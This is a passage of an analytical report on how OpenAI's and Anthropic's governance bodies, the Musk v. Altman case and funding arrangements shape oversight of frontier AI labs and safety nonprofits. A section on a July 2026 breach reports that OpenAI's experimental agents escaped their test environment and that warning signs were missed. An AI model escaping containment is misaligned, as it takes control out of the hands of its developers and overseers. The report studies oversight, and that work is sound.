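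Several groups opposed the change. In February 2025 Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the charity's assets, which OpenAI's board rejected. Musk owned a rival lab, xAI, so he was not a neutral bidder, but the offer made it harder to set a low price on what the charity was giving up. (WellPoint's flotation had a similar effect in the Blue Cross case.) Twelve former employees filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit against the change. Others joined law professors and AI researchers in open letters called *Not for Private Gain*, which urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped organise the letters. Dozens of California charities and foundations appealed separately to their attorney general.

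On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all, and attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. It kept the rest of the plan, including the removal of the profit caps. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". This fits the pattern DiMaggio and Powell described, since OpenAI was giving up an unusual structure partly because its competitors had ordinary ones.

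OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object on certain conditions about control and safety.

| | Charity, 2015 | Capped-profit company, 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Structure since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the work? | Charity's board | Charity's board | Company's board | Charity appoints the company's directors |
| Limit on investors' returns | No investors | 100 times at first, lower later | None | None |
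| Charity's financial claim | Everything | Whatever exceeded the caps | Shares, value undecided | 26 per cent, and more if the company's value grows over tenfold |

Many people treated the result as a victory for the opponents, but Obsolete argues that OpenAI got most of what it had originally wanted, because the charity's board and the company's board had the same members except for one. The opponents lost on the caps, but they did win something, since charity directors have a duty to the mission that an attorney general can enforce.

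Whether the charity got a bad deal depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let V be the company's total value and C the most that all the capped investors and employees could ever have received. In simplified form, the charity's share would be

V − C under the old caps (or zero if V is less than C), and 0.26V under the new structure

The charity would get the same amount under the caps as from its new stake when V = C / 0.74, or about 1.35 times C. If C were $1 trillion and the company were worth $500 billion, the charity would get nothing under the caps, while its new stake would be worth $130 billion. At $5 trillion, it would get $4 trillion under the caps, while the new stake would be worth $1.3 trillion, plus some extra shares for passing the growth target. The charity gave up most of its claim on an extreme success for a large sum it can count on much sooner.

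The 2019 structure was designed for the possibility that OpenAI would become extremely successful. Brockman wrote at the time that if OpenAI succeeded, all but a fraction of the value would be "returned to the world". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the restructuring that removed the caps the greatest theft in human history, and thinks the charity deserved 20 to 40 per cent of the company for its control alone, before any payment for the lost profits. Theft seems too strong a word, because the charity kept its control and two public officials examined the deal. But investors would have had little reason to insist on removing the caps if they had thought their returns would never reach them.

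### Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and started again in federal court in August. He had pleaded 26 claims, of which only four were still set for trial by April 2026, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). Days before the trial he dropped his claims of fraud. Two remained:

- Breach of charitable trust, meaning that Altman and Brockman had taken donations for a charitable purpose and used them for something else.
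- Unjust enrichment, meaning that they had made money from this that they should not keep.

Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. He wanted around $134 billion to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman removed from the board, and the for-profit structure undone. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had refused to block the restructuring before trial. In January 2026 she also refused to dismiss the case, saying there was "plenty of evidence" for a jury to consider, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

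The most damaging document was Brockman's private journal. In late 2017 he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out, and in another passage he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he told the court his stake in OpenAI was now worth about $30 billion. The journal shows that at least one founder was thinking about a for-profit, his own wealth and whether the move might wrong a donor more than a year before the for-profit company existed. But he was recording a private worry, not making a legal promise, and he wrote it during a quarrel with Musk over who would be in charge.

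Other evidence weakens Musk's claim that he gave money only on condition that OpenAI stayed a charity. He had been ready to accept a for-profit company if he controlled it. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his gifts had no conditions attached and that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are".

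On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust, so he could not sue over a breach he knew about before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete only in 2023, when, he said, Microsoft's $10 billion investment removed the profit caps. (OpenAI announced the end of the caps in May 2025.) The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and also dismissed the claims against Microsoft.

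The jury answered only the question about timing, so no court has decided whether OpenAI's founders broke a charitable trust. Both sides claimed more than the verdict supports. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jurors had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". Musk wrote that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that the defendants had stolen a charity.

The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk said the same day he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. News outlets had reported no ruling from that court by early December. The appeal would be hard to win, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The judge said that substantial evidence supported this one, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against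 OpenAI* (2026). In June, OpenAI said it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports.

Elon Musk, the world's richest man, funded the case for more than two years and still lost because he sued too late. Donors to a smaller charity have little hope of enforcing its mission in court, especially when the change comes in stages and each stage starts a time limit for suing.

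### How OpenAI's language changed

American charities describe their mission in their yearly tax filings, which show how OpenAI's wording changed. In its filing for 2016, OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build safe AI as part of a larger community and to share its plans openly. Two years later, it had removed the sentence on community and sharing. By 2021, its stated aim was to build general-purpose AI itself instead of helping the world do so. In the filing for 2023, OpenAI still promised AI that "safely benefits humanity", free from the need for a financial return. In the filing for 2024, it dropped "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and stated its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

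OpenAI had used nearly the same words in its public charter since 2018, so that last change was less sudden than it looks. The phrase about financial return had also been hard to reconcile with the facts since 2019. Even so, OpenAI changed its practices before its stated mission, as Grimes and colleagues would expect.

For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They counted how often words from 75 groups of related terms appeared, and read the articles that mentioned ethics. Only 16 articles, or 3.8 per cent, contained any form of the word "ethics", mostly in passing. In 2024 the articles used "safe" and related words 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. Of 180 research publications, 17 per cent mentioned ethics, and two of the three that mentioned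 it most had outside co-authors.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a narrower, more technical idea of safety, which moved attention away from justice. They call this "ethics washing". Their data support the claim about safety better than the claim that attention moved away from justice. The website articles did not mention ethics from 2015 to 2018, when OpenAI was purely a charity, so the counts don't show that it gave up an earlier concern. The totals are also raw numbers, so part of the growth in "safe" must come from OpenAI publishing more. The 2017 surge in "policy" is misleading too, because in one branch of machine learning the word means a program's rule for choosing its next action. The study is stronger evidence of which subjects OpenAI prefers to discuss than of whether its conduct changed.

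### Did OpenAI need the money?

OpenAI argues that a lab funded by donations could not have paid for frontier research, and the figures mostly support this. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so ten years of donations would have paid for about one such model, with little left for salaries. Obsolete cites a projection that OpenAI would use up $115 billion in cash by 2029. The funders on Manifund's list together expect to give less than $2 billion to AI safety in 2026. Ai2, which is backed by a billionaire's fortune, lost the core of its model-building team to Microsoft that year.

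Critics reply that OpenAI chose the goal that made this money necessary. Its founders had promised research that would benefit humanity, which did not require training the largest models in the world. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers used very little computing power to develop a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, which became a standard way of making models follow instructions. METR and Redwood have also had real influence without building a frontier model. OpenAI's answer, in its 2018 charter, was that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough and that it had to be at the cutting edge to affect how AGI turned out. METR's dependence on companies for access to models partly supports this argument. But the argument sets no limit on spending, because the cost of staying at the cutting edge rises with whatever competitors spend.

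The case for taking investors' money in 2019 is much stronger than the case for removing the caps in 2025. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit structure. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times the investment does not really constrain fundraising. OpenAI had raised many billions of dollars with caps in place, although the most recent investors had demanded that it remove them. OpenAI may have needed to drop the caps to raise money as quickly as it wanted, but nobody has shown that it would have failed if it had kept them.

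OpenAI's record is mixed on the four questions that separate drift from sound adaptation. It published its reasons before each major change. But the people who made or supported the changes stood to gain enormously, including Brockman and much of the staff (Altman said he held no shares). OpenAI never said in advance what result would show that commercial work had stopped serving the mission, so no one could check Brockman's 2019 promise to refuse harmful licences. By November 2023 OpenAI could no longer go back, since the board could not even change the chief executive without risking the loss of nearly all the company's staff.

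## Do the bodies set above OpenAI and Anthropic hold real power?

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, as it was entitled to do, but he was back within five days. To have real power, people with legal rights over a company also need to know what it is doing, be willing to act, and be able to hold out when staff and investors object. The OpenAI Foundation received new rights over OpenAI in October 2025. Anthropic was never a charity and has no charity above it, but it has given a separate trust the right to choose most of its directors.

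### What OpenAI agreed with two states

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, and both set conditions. California's conditions are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection with largely the same terms. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she represents a charity's beneficiaries under Delaware law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity.

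The most unusual condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters. On everything else, including lobbying, they can balance the two, as a PBC's directors normally do. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) regrets this gap.

The charity's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest single power. It can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the charity's board but not on the company's. He may attend all the company board's meetings and receives the same regular information as its directors.

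Outsiders can't tell how much the committee may forbid besides releases. A contract between the charity and the company gives the committee a right to approve actions on safety and security, "consistent with current practice", meaning the practice before the restructuring. A document from September 2024 apparently describes that practice, but Not For Private Gain notes that it isn't public.

The conditions required the charity to have, within a year, a second director who did not also serve on the company's board. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. The charity can use the company's staff, research and models for free, and if the two disagree about how much it reasonably needs, the charity's board decides.

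Bonta, California's attorney general, gets information and advance notice but has no veto. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and some of the charity's directors twice a year. The charity must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company, a new mission, a loss of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to study such a change at the charity's expense, but he would have to go to court to stop it.

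The state also has an economic interest in keeping OpenAI. The memorandum opens with the jobs and tax revenue the company brings to California, and its first condition is that both headquarters stay there. Resource dependence can affect regulators too, since an official who pushes a large employer too hard risks driving it away.

Not For Private Gain judged the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's December 2024 plan to end the charity's control. But the charity has less power than it did under the earlier structure, when it managed the company and had a separate right to govern AGI once OpenAI built it. The charity no longer has that right. The company did readopt OpenAI's 2018 charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. But the promise is not in the company's certificate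 of incorporation, so it probably isn't legally binding.

### Control without ownership

The OpenAI Foundation controls the company through Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint and remove directors. Its 26 per cent stake is made up of separate, ordinary shares. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still choose the board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, has to keep about 9 per cent of its company to hold a majority of the votes.

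The company also needs the charity's written approval to change its public benefit, issue more Class N shares, or sell itself or its main assets. The charity keeps these approval rights as long as it holds its Class N shares, and only its board can decide to give up those shares.

The 26 per cent stake still helps to protect directors. Not For Private Gain found that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Suppose every ordinary share has one vote, and the charity owns a fraction f of them and votes to keep a director. The fraction of the other shares that would have to vote for removal is

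(2/3) / (1 − f)

The charity's 26 per cent stake lets it keep a director in place unless holders of about 90 per cent of the other shares vote for removal. If it sold its whole stake, that threshold would fall to 67 per cent. Investors could then more easily remove a director who put the mission first, but the charity would still choose the replacement, so they would have to keep removing directors until it gave in.

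Owning shares also gives the charity a reason not to use its powers. If halting a release cut the value of an $850 billion company by 1 per cent, the Foundation's stake would lose about $2.2 billion. The directors wouldn't lose that money personally, but they could sincerely believe that the charity would do more good with it than by delaying a model whose dangers were uncertain. Not For Private Gain also warns that the extra shares the Foundation would receive for tenfold growth could bias the safety committee towards speed, because the company has only 15 years to reach the target.

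### The first year of the new structure

In autumn 2026, a year after the agreement, a group of critics published *OpenAI Report Card*. They had written to Bonta in May to complain that the board structure did too little to protect independent oversight. They conceded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for control by the charity, but said it had not fulfilled the intent of those requirements.

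Their main complaint is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. When those nine consider whether the charity should remove the company's directors, they are considering whether to remove themselves. Training can remind them which duty applies at which meeting, but they will still have the same colleagues and remember what they argued for at the previous meeting.

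OpenAI met the condition for a second separate director on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano. The critics called this the bare minimum and suggested it was a public relations move, because it came soon after the Hugging Face breach. But Christiano is unusually well qualified. He helped invent the method of training models on human feedback and had already served as a trustee at Anthropic. His appointment meets Not For Private Gain's earlier request for a new, independent director with relevant expertise.

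Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He joined the safety committee, and said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. A charity that wanted only friendly directors would probably not have chosen him, but he has only one of the board's 11 votes. The two directors who joined in July, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards.

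The critics also list directors' outside interests:

- OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras.
- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that was discussing power sales to OpenAI.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI.

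*OpenAI Report Card* describes this as a pattern of self-dealing. A stake alone doesn't show that its owner influenced a contract, and conflict rules of the kind the memorandum requires may have kept these people out of the decisions. The stakes matter more as evidence about independence, because directors whose other businesses gain when OpenAI spends or grows have a reason to dislike a long delay, even if they never break a rule.

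The memorandum does not require the Foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly, so the critics overstate their case when they write that it does. It gives the Foundation a right to the company's help but lets the Foundation decide whether to ask. That discretion is a weakness in the agreement, because part-time directors can hardly supervise a company with thousands of employees by themselves.

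OpenAI has answered criticism of its safety record mainly with new commitments. After the breach, it disclosed other incidents and wrote to California's governor to support stronger rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. It defends the structure by arguing that the Foundation gains from the company's success and can spend the proceeds on its mission. Christiano adds that the other members of the committee, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leaders take the risks seriously. He can see more than the critics, but he had only just joined when he wrote this.

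### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of July 2026 tested the new structure nine months after it took effect. OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was still testing experimental models, so the committee's power to halt a release applied too late to prevent the breach. But the committee also oversees safety in model development, including how carefully models are tested. Bonta's right to quarterly meetings did not prevent the breach either. A regulator can learn from meetings only what the company's managers know, and they seem to have missed the warning signs.

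OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. According to InternetUA's version of a TechCrunch report (2026), the committee had the final say on the release, and Kolter had not publicly commented on the recent incidents. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The committee may have demanded changes to Astra in private, but the public has no way to know.

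Bonta reacted more visibly, announcing a formal investigation in August and serving a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.

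California's lawsuit names both OpenAI and the foundation that supervises it as defendants. The heading of the complaint cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws also apply to companies that have never had a charity above them, and Bonta could bring a similar case against Anthropic. The suit is therefore better evidence that a state will act against a frontier lab than that the 2025 conditions work. It also weakens the worry that California would go easy on OpenAI to keep jobs in the state.

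According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Federal Trade Commission demanded safety documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. A House committee is investigating OpenAI, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings before the company goes public.

OpenAI's planned listing would bring in many more shareholders with no duty to the mission. In July 2026 Bracy and Aguilar urged the SEC to delay the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks of its structure to investors. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations that want stricter oversight. Clear disclosure could also help the charity, because investors who had read that directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions would find it harder to complain when directors did so.

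### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic had no charitable assets to protect, so no attorney general could demand conditions like OpenAI's. Its founders set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust voluntarily. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it is a purpose trust, which means its trustees manage it to achieve a stated aim, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people.

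The trust has five seats, each with a one-year term. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and trustees have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's announcement of a new trustee. Four seats were filled in late October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and physicist Christopher Stubbs.

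The four trustees have little obvious need for Anthropic's money or approval, which is an advantage over directors who do business with the company they oversee. But none of them made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The trustees would need expert advice to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release, and much of the best expertise is inside Anthropic.

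The trust's power comes from a single Class T share. The share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. The trust can't vote on other shareholder matters, and the share pays it nothing. It has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It can advise, and Anthropic must notify it in advance of certain major actions. If it objects, it has to act through the directors it chose.

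Shortly before the listing, the trust was not fully using even this right. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, describes a board of seven seats in early October. The trust could fill four but had filled only three, because it had not replaced a director who resigned in May. The other three directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. The six directors could split three to three, and Dario Amodei could normally break the tie.

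For about five months, the trust had the right to choose a majority of the directors but had not filled the seat that would give it one. The trustees may have been looking for the right person, and the vacancy might have made no difference, since directors don't always vote in blocs. Still, leaving a decisive seat empty for that long suggests that the trustees didn't expect a close vote.

### The founders' share

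Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), and listed on 19 November 2026. CBS News reported that the shares opened at $111.50 and, at their peak that day, valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion.

The new public shareholders have little influence over how Anthropic is run. Under the plan in its filing, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds one Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. The founders use that share to elect every director the trust doesn't choose, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public Class A shares. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

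Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million ordinary shares. At the offer price, the seven founders together owned roughly 9 per cent of Anthropic. If they keep their promise to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, they will own less than 2 per cent but still have more than half of the general votes. This voting control protects Anthropic from investors who want it to cut spending on safety. It also means that investors cannot overrule the founders if the founders lose interest in safety.

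Class N shares control the board at OpenAI but carry almost no votes at Anthropic. Amazon and Google hold much of Anthropic's Class N stock, so two companies that Anthropic relies on for money and computing power can't vote against its founders. They can still apply pressure as suppliers, the way Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023.

### Who can overrule the trust?

People outside Anthropic have argued for years about whether shareholders could abolish the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the 2026 filing, warned that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or end it. Later, loops found no such power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. Even turning the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Any way to override the trust therefore had to be in the trust's own agreement, which was still secret in early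 October.

Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees receive Class E shares, which pay nothing and carry votes only on certain matters. On this reading, the trust is better protected against outside investors, who can't overrule it, than against management and staff acting together.

The same alliance beat OpenAI's board in 2023. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign, while Anthropic's staff would have a formal vote. Employees may be good judges of whether the trustees have misunderstood something, and the founders apparently can't override the trust without them. But many employees own stock worth far more than their salaries, and in a dispute over halting a profitable product, they would share the founders' financial interest.

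The trust's position may improve with time because its share does not expire, while the founders' share ends when enough of them leave. The trust would then be the strongest body in the company, if its trustees had kept up with the technology and were used to making decisions.

### Who can sue?

Only shareholders can enforce a Delaware public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests. To do so, they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Someone harmed by an AI system could sue over the harm but could not ask a court to enforce the company's mission.

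Listing made it much easier for Anthropic's shareholders to take the directors to court. When the company was private and worth $900 billion, they needed a 2 per cent stake, which cost $18 billion. At the offer price, about 24,000 shares are now enough, and several people can pool theirs, so a charity or a group of former employees could afford to sue. Public shareholders can do this even if they can't outvote the founders. Until OpenAI lists, its shareholders need 2 per cent, which would cost $17 billion if the company is worth $850 billion.

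Such a suit would be hard to win. Under the Delaware Code, directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that every sensible person would reject. A board that held a proper meeting, heard from safety staff and then released a risky model would probably meet that standard. A vague mission makes the case even harder. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

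PBC status mainly protects directors who want to put the mission first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a PBC could weigh other considerations and reject a high offer from a buyer they considered reckless, though the law would seldom require them to.

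OpenAI is subject to extra enforcement because its Foundation is a charity. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the attorneys general could step in if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. The attorneys general could also sue over breaches of the 2025 conditions. No official has this role at Anthropic. Bonta said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at both companies (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*), but at Anthropic he could enforce only laws that apply to any business.

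| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Appoints all the company's directors | Appoints a majority; the founders' share elects the rest |
| Removal | Can remove any director; two-thirds of shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board a year | Can remove the directors it elects |
| Information | Safety chair attends company board meetings; charity can call on staff, research and models | Advance notice of certain major actions |
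| Veto | Can halt releases; must approve a sale or a change of mission | None over releases |
| Money at stake | 26 per cent of the company, and more if it grows tenfold | None for trustees |
| Outside enforcement | Two attorneys general, and shareholders | Shareholders |
| Main weakness | Nine of 11 directors also run the company's board | Founders and employees can apparently overrule it |

The OpenAI Foundation has much stronger powers than Anthropic's trustees, but most of the people who hold those powers also have duties to the company. The trustees are more independent. Neither company has tried giving the Foundation's powers to people who, like Anthropic's trustees, have no seat in the business and no money in it.

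### What would count as a use of the power?

Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and the same test suits the bodies above them. Appointing a respected expert or holding regular meetings only prepares such a body to use its power. It uses that power when it makes the company do something that managers opposed and that costs money or takes time, and when the decision lasts. The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 failed this test only because it was reversed.

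The clearest example of real power at OpenAI would be the safety committee delaying a model that had passed the company's own thresholds. The charity could also remove a company director over safety, or insist on the staff and computing power to run its own tests. At Anthropic, the trust could replace a director who had voted to release a model against its advice, or appoint someone the founders didn't want. As of early December 2026, none of these bodies had publicly done any of these things.

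That silence is hard to interpret. A veto can work without being used, because managers who expect the committee to reject a model may delay it themselves. If a committee doing its job would delay one release in five, it would have an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing ten in a row. Ten releases without a delay would therefore give outsiders good reason to suspect that the committee was too lenient, but only if they would hear about a delay.

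Better records would largely solve this problem. Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to require written evidence, made at the time, of how the safety committee reached each important decision. OpenAI, which must already publish a report on its mission at least once a year, could also publish a summary for each release listing what the committee saw, how long it had, what changes it asked for and whether the company made them. Anthropic could do the same for the trust's advice, including when its board chose not to follow it.

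## Which safeguards could a safety nonprofit adopt, and what would they cost?

A safety nonprofit can choose its safeguards while it is still small, before staff, investors or donors have much to lose from them. Suppose one spends $30 million a year, of which $20 million is pay for about 50 people and $10 million covers computing, offices and everything else. One foundation supplies 80 per cent of its income and two others 10 per cent each.

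### An endowment

To live entirely on an endowment, the nonprofit needs its yearly budget divided by the share of the fund it spends each year. At a 4 per cent payout that is $750 million, and at 5 per cent it is $600 million. The fund lasts for ever only if

investment return − payout rate ≥ yearly growth in costs

With a 7 per cent return and costs rising 3 per cent a year, a 4 per cent payout just meets this condition. A 5 per cent payout doesn't, and the $600 million would run out in about 42 years.

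Researchers' pay may rise much faster than 3 per cent a year. METR's advertised salaries seem to have risen by roughly 17 per cent a year since 2023. If the nonprofit's pay bill rose 10 per cent a year and its other costs 3 per cent, its budget would reach $65 million after ten years. The $600 million would then last 19 years and the $750 million only 23. Pay probably won't rise that fast for two decades, since a $400,000 salary would become $2.7 million. But even one decade of such growth would leave the endowment far too small to last.

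A safety nonprofit could keep up with rising salaries by owning AI shares, because the boom that drives up researchers' pay also drives up share prices. Epoch AI reports in *Funders* that it puts part of its money into AI and semiconductor stocks within a diversified portfolio, partly because any gains would come when its work matters most. This is a reasonable financial strategy, but share prices can fall while the models remain dangerous. If the nonprofit held its whole $750 million in AI shares and they lost 60 per cent, a 4 per cent payout would yield $12 million, and donors who had made their money from AI would probably be cutting back too.

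AI shares would also make the nonprofit's reports harder to believe. If it held $150 million in one frontier lab, a critical report that knocked 1 per cent off the share price would cost it $1.5 million, more than the yearly pay of three researchers. An organisation that judges AI companies should probably do without this hedge. Avoiding AI shares takes some effort, because ordinary index funds of American shares hold a lot of them.

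The other difficulty is finding a donor. A gift of $750 million would be nearly five times Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, but less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic's founders have pledged. The most likely donors are therefore people with AI shares. The nonprofit could sell the shares as soon as it received them, and the donor could not then pressure it by refusing to renew its funding. Like Ai2, the nonprofit would probably become a private foundation, which would subject it to stricter rules and a tax on its investment income.

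### Funding terms

Most safety nonprofits will have to keep raising money, so the terms of their grants matter more than endowment calculations. The hypothetical nonprofit scores 0.66 on the concentration index H, where 1 means a single donor. The table shows how five changes would affect it.

| Change | New H | New dependence |
|---|---|---|
| The main donor signs an unrestricted grant for five years | 0.66 | The renewal decision in year five |
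| A 40 per cent cap on any donor, with two new donors giving $6 million each | 0.26 | More donors to find and keep |
| A reserve of $30 million | 0.66 | Whoever gives the reserve, but only once |
| A pooled fund with 20 equal donors pays for everything | 0.05 by donor, 1 by decision-maker | The fund's managers |
| A government replaces $6 million of the main donor's money | 0.42 | Ministers and their budgets |

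The cap looks like the best safeguard in theory, but it would sharply reduce the nonprofit's budget if new donors don't appear. If the main donor can provide at most a share c of the budget, and everyone else gives O dollars, the largest possible budget is O / (1 − c). Here that is $6 million / 0.6, or $10 million, so the nonprofit would have to give up two-thirds of its work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, by Coefficient's staff, reports that some grantees that could use more money have funding gaps because they are trying to diversify and money from other funders is scarcer. A cap that tightened over several years would do less damage.

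FAR.AI caps one type of income rather than each donor's share. Its consulting policy, in *We are committed to transparency*, allows at most 10 per cent of its revenue to come from for-profit AI developers and charities acting on their behalf. The same rule would limit the hypothetical nonprofit to $3 million a year of company money, an amount it could afford to lose. The cap does not seem to cover personal gifts from frontier lab staff.

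Long grants leave H unchanged but reduce the donor's power between renewals. Coefficient has supplied about 96 per cent of the roughly $50 million in donations that Epoch AI lists with amounts since June 2022. Coefficient's latest listed donation, $22.7 million in October 2026, is a third of Epoch's three-year renewal, so it looks like the first yearly instalment. The invented nonprofit could ask its main donor to split its $24 million a year into three equal grants that end in different years. No single decision could then remove more than $8 million of yearly income. The drawback is that the donor could not withdraw as quickly if the nonprofit's work got worse.

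A reserve of $30 million would replace the main donor's money for 15 months without any cuts. Building it by saving 5 per cent of the budget each year would take 20 years, so in practice a donor has to provide it. Some donors give less to charities that have large reserves.

A pooled fund can hide its donors' names from the nonprofit, so that the nonprofit can't soften a report to please them. But this also prevents readers from checking whether the donors own shares in AI companies. The fund could solve this by disclosing the donors' names and AI holdings only to an outside auditor. METR accepts money from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy and the German charity Effektiv Spenden. Its ban on gifts from frontier lab employees covers donations made "by or at the direction of" them, which seems to let an employee's money reach METR through a pooled fund if the employee didn't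 direct it there.

Public money, which METR has a little of, is useful mainly because it depends less directly on AI share prices. But a government trying to attract jobs and investment from AI companies may still dislike a critical report, so public money works best as one source among several.

### Written rights to publish

An evaluator with secure funding still needs a company's permission to publish what it learns there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out terms for evaluators who work inside frontier labs. The evaluators would get the same access as senior staff doing similar work, and the company would have to give reasons for refusing any further request. The company could remove narrowly defined sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the cuts affected their conclusions.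 The company would also promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed limits.

Charnock and colleagues also describe a weaker arrangement that companies might accept more readily. The company could block publication of the findings, but the evaluator could still announce that the assessment had taken place, with its purpose and dates. This would have prevented companies from withdrawing from METR's 2026 risk report without public notice, as METR allowed them to do. Companies would also have a reason not to block findings casually, since readers would notice the missing report.

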